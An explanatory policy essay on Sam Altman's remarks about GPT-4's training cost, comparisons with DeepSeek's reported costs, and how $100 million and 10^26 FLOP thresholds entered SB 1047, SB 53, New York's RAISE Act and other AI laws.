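In India in June 2023, a venture capitalist asked Altman whether three very good Indian engineers could build something substantial with "not $100M, but $10M". Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) quotes his answer: "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". Altman added that they shouldn't try, that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both things. The questioner's mention of $100 million makes it a little more likely that the puzzling "much more" quotation in Reuters originated in this conversation, but it does not show that Altman ever said those words.

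The clip resurfaced in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek was in the news for a model that it said had cost $5.6 million to train. X users mocked Altman for having dismissed a budget almost twice that size. The entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand called the answer "pretty hilarious in retrospect". Altman praised DeepSeek's newer model, R1, as impressive for its price and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models.

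A week later he was back in India, on stage with the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Storyboard18 quotes him as saying that the 2023 remark had perhaps been "taken out of context". He still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models. But he said developers had learned a lot about small models and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and that building a small reasoning model was now "doable", though not cheap. He expected the cost of the frontier to keep rising exponentially, along with the economic value of the results.

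This was a narrower claim than "totally hopeless", but the original answer had also been about competing with OpenAI on foundation models, not about building a useful AI product. The accounts of other Chinese developers suggest that $10 million would still cover little of the cost of competing. Denain and Wu put a year's research computing at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, and neither company was at the frontier.

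### Comparing DeepSeek with GPT-4

Altman's figure is often cited alongside two from DeepSeek, though the three measure different things. DeepSeek's are $5.6 million for V3, the model behind the January 2025 headlines, and $294,000 for R1, a figure it disclosed that September.

| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | More than $100 million | $5.6 million | $294,000 |
| Released | March 2023 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
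| Chips | Nvidia A100, reportedly | Nvidia H800 | Nvidia H800 |
| What it counts | Unknown | Final run at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour | Further training of V3 to reason |

The R1 figure is the most misleading of these when quoted alone, because it excludes the cost of training V3, whose base model DeepSeek trained further to make R1. Anyone starting from scratch would have to pay for both, about $5.9 million in total. The CMA had described even cheaper examples in 2023. Researchers had made the chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna for $600 and $300 by adapting LLaMA, which Meta had already spent an estimated $4 million training.

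The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" states that its $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries. Altman's figure may include all of these. The closest equivalent for GPT-4 is Stanford HAI's estimate of $78 million, based on cloud computing prices. By that estimate, GPT-4 cost about 14 times as much as V3, compared with about 18 times if $100 million is used.

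The chips account for more of the gap. DeepSeek's H800s are much faster than the A100s on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. Denain and Wu give the H800's top speed as 989 trillion operations a second, about 3.2 times the A100's. The H800 does have slower connections than the H100, and commentators stressed that DeepSeek had worked with less advanced chips than its American rivals. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, the same training on H800s would have taken about 18 million chip-hours at similar efficiency. At DeepSeek's $2 an hour, the cost would have been about $36 million, a little over six times that of V3.

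A sixfold saving is still large, and it came from using less computing, since the comparison now assumes the same chips and rental price. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek therefore showed that a company could surpass GPT-4 for much less than OpenAI had spent, a little over two years after OpenAI finished training it. That is a narrower claim than saying a company could build the best model of 2025 from scratch on a total budget of $5.6 million, which DeepSeek did not show.

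The price of using a model with a given level of ability has fallen faster still. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and 9- to 900-fold a year on other tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured a decline of about 13-fold a year since 2023 across five tests. These rates are for running models, so they cannot be used to convert the $100 million into what training GPT-4 would cost today.

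Training an equivalent model gets cheaper partly because latecomers can avoid the leaders' mistakes. Denain and Wu describe how latecomers learn from publications and rumours, or train on a leading model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose. If latecomers need fewer experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing than of the leaders'. That was true of MiniMax but not clearly of Z.ai, whose share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

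## Did the figure shape laws that set a cost or compute threshold?

There is no good evidence that Altman's figure shaped these laws. SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, set the same sum, $100 million, as the minimum training cost of the models it covered, and New York lawmakers used it a year later. But California's number seems to have started as a rough price for the quantity of computing set in a federal order.

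### Why lawmakers count computing or money

Laws on frontier models usually require developers to take steps before release, such as testing for dangerous abilities. Nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained and tested it, so lawmakers need an earlier way to decide which models to cover. Developers can estimate both FLOP and cost before training because they know roughly how many chips they will use and for how long. A threshold on either number also leaves out small developers, who can't pay for that much computing.

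The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for lawmakers, reports a further reason for counting FLOP, given by state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. A model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, though performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models at the time were thought to have used about 10^25 FLOP. Tests suggested that they were not yet dangerous but showed warning signs, so Wiener wanted developers to test any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

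President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already set a threshold in compute rather than money, at 10^26 FLOP. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Jack Clark, 2024) says the order required companies to tell the government about general-purpose models above that threshold and show how they had tested them. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The European Union's AI Act also uses compute rather than money, with a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Above it, a model counts as a potential "systemic risk", and its developer must assess risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

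### SB 1047's definition of cost

SB 1047 didn't either when Wiener introduced it in February 2024. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, said that training a system with more than 10^26 FLOP would cost "over $100,000,000" and described such systems as far more capable than any yet built. At this stage, the $100 million was only an estimate of what that much compute would cost.

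The $100 million figure became a legal test in June, when Wiener announced at a town hall event covered by Transformer that the bill would apply only to models that cost at least that much and exceeded 10^26 FLOP. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said. The amendment that added the cost test also removed a clause that had extended the bill to models trained with less computing but expected to perform as well.

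AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, gives a late text of the bill. The bill calculates cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assesses them. A company in OpenAI's position would have had to price its chip-hours at market prices even if Microsoft gave it a discount. The calculation excludes salaries and data. The bill therefore uses the cloud-price cost, which is also the basis of the $78 million estimate for GPT-4. This measure is far more precise than anything Altman said.

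The June amendment had referred to prices "at the time of training", which could change during a long run. With prices fixed at the start, a developer could work out beforehand whether the law would apply.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) records that the Senate received the veto on 29 September 2024.

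### Looking for Altman in the record

The long quotations from Altman in the Senate committee's analysis are about safety testing, and come from his written testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, a month after the MIT event. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024) uses details of GPT-4's training from the leak in an argument about fine-tuning, with a warning that they might not be entirely reliable. It does not mention Altman's remark about cost.

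One of the bill's sponsors, the campaign group Encode Justice, wrote to the Senate committee that models above 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million and "do not yet publicly exist". GPT-4 had been publicly available for a year by then, so the group was not using $100 million as GPT-4's training cost.

The arithmetic also suggests that Altman's figure was not the source. GPT-4 reportedly took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Scaling up his figure would have put the cost of a model at the threshold above $500 million. In March 2024, Clark estimated that cost at $104 million, using chip speeds and rental prices rather than GPT-4.

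The clearest link is in an explainer on the website California Compute, which says Altman acknowledged that GPT-4 cost "approximately this much to train", omitting his "more than". The explainer uses the remark to show how large the threshold was, not to explain its origin. Someone involved in the drafting may well have had GPT-4 in mind, since its training cost was the best known of any model's. But $100 million is also an obvious round number, so the match is not evidence of influence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later proposed a $100 million threshold for a different bill, based on a company's annual revenue.

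### From training cost to revenue

New York's RAISE Act made the most use of dollar thresholds. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). According to a summary on JD Supra, the law applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It also covered smaller models trained on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

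Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments removed the cost test for models. Under the definitions in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue of $500 million or more in the previous year.

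New York copied this design from SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025 after SB 1047 failed. The Assembly committee had proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, but the enacted law set it at $500 million.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and none of the three surviving laws takes into account what a model cost to train. The EU's duties for the largest models have applied since August 2025, and SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state laws may still be challenged, because a later White House order told the Justice Department to contest state laws that conflict with federal policy (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026).

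### GPT-4 under each test

Suppose that GPT-4 were a new model, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a cloud-price cost of $78 million.

| Law or bill | Test for a model | Status in December 2026 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force | Covered |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revoked | Not covered |
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million at cloud prices | Vetoed | Not covered |
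| RAISE Act, first version | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing | Replaced | Not covered |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | In force | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect January 2027 | Not covered |

GPT-4's training compute is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. These results don't depend on what Altman meant. Even if the final run had cost $400 million, SB 1047 would not have covered GPT-4, because a model had to meet both the cost and compute thresholds.

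Altman's exact meaning would matter under a law that used only a cost threshold. A bill proposed in Michigan would cover any developer that had spent over $100 million on training a single model in the past twelve months. OpenAI would have been exempt under the $78 million estimate but covered under Altman's figure, if the spending he meant was of the kind the bill counted and fell within a year.

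### What $100 million buys

Clark's calculation for Nvidia's H100 converts FLOP into dollars in three steps. He assumes that the chip performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second at best, that training achieves 40% of this, and that a chip-hour costs $2:

FLOP per chip-hour = 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18

Chip-hours = 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million

Cost = 34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

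He then multiplies by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failures, which gives the $104 million. The top speed is for 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about half as fast in the more precise 16-bit format, which was the usual choice for training on the older A100.

| Basis | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100s at the rate implied by GPT-4's $78 million | $390 million | 2.6 × 10^25 |
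| A100s at 60% of top speed and $0.80 an hour (Clark) | $119 million | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| H100s in 16-bit, at 40% and $2 an hour | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| H100s in 8-bit, at 40% and $2 an hour (Clark) | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The amount of training the same money buys differs more than fivefold between the top and bottom rows. Newer chips explain only part of that difference. The two A100 rows cover the same hardware but still differ more than threefold, because Clark assumed a lower rental price and a much more efficient run than the leak suggests OpenAI achieved.

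When 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million, any model that passes the compute test also passes the cost test, so the cost test has no effect. Once that much compute costs less than $100 million, a model can pass the compute test but fail the cost test. On Clark's 8-bit assumptions, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $83 million. SB 1047 would have exempted that model, but SB 53, which has no cost test, covers it.

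The gap widens with time. To write down old chips, Cottier and colleagues assumed that computing per dollar improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 38%, a year. At that rate, $100 million would buy ten times as much FLOP after about seven years, and a 10^26 FLOP run that cost $140 million in March 2024 would cost around $59 million by December 2026. Rents also depend on how scarce chips are, so actual prices won't follow this path exactly. SB 1047's inflation adjustment would have widened the gap further by raising the dollar threshold.

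### The argument over cost tests

Wiener argued that the cost test would limit the bill to companies that could afford to comply. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes him as wanting to leave startups "free to innovate without any new burdens". Each year more companies can afford a given number of FLOP, so a compute test alone would eventually cover developers nobody considers large. The Assembly committee raised the related problem that strict testing of models trained with 10^26 FLOP might make no sense in five years if models a thousand times larger existed by then.

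Not all supporters of the bill welcomed the change. The blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected to the word "and" between the two tests: "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." As chips got cheaper and training methods improved, developers would be able to train increasingly capable models for less than $100 million. The Assembly committee saw the same risk and said that lawmakers might have to lower the amount if 10^26 models proved dangerous after the cost of training them had fallen.

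Zvi also gave the best reply. He argued that the leading companies would soon be spending far more than $100 million, so a model that fell below the threshold would probably be weaker than ones the law already covered. And a developer with $100 million to spend on computing could hardly claim to be too small to comply. This makes the loosening less serious than it looks, but only while the law covers the leading companies and those companies are careful.

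Accounting is a harder problem. Using market prices stops a developer from staying under the threshold through a private discount, and Zvi praised a similar change to the bill's damages clause as protection against "Hollywood Accounting". But market prices don't settle which chip-hours count. Clark's allowance for failures raises the cost of a run from $69 million to $104 million, and SB 1047's definition of a covered model did not mention failed or restarted runs. Two honest developers could have trained the same model and reached opposite conclusions about whether the law applied. A compute threshold leaves the same doubt about failed runs, but it doesn't require anyone to agree on a price.

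The most damaging objection to SB 1047 was that neither cost nor computing measures danger. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that smaller models could present much greater risks than large ones. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, Newsom gave a similar reason for the veto, that the bill was based on a model's size and not on where people would use it. Wiener had argued more narrowly that, without testing, nobody could rule out dangerous abilities in models larger than any yet built. He didn't claim that every large model was dangerous or every small one safe.

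DeepSeek V3 supports the critics' case, because it is a better model than the original GPT-4 but falls below even the European threshold. At Clark's 8-bit rate, its $5.6 million final run works out to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The $5 million clause in New York's first version would have covered some cheap models, but only those trained with the help of a larger one. New York then adopted California's definition, which has no such clause.

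Both states use revenue to single out large developers, and revenue is easier to check because it comes from a company's accounts. But this test also has a gap, because a well-funded laboratory can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it sells anything. Under the New York law, such a developer would still have to publish a transparency report on a model above 10^26 FLOP, but it would avoid the heavier duties until its revenue reached the threshold.
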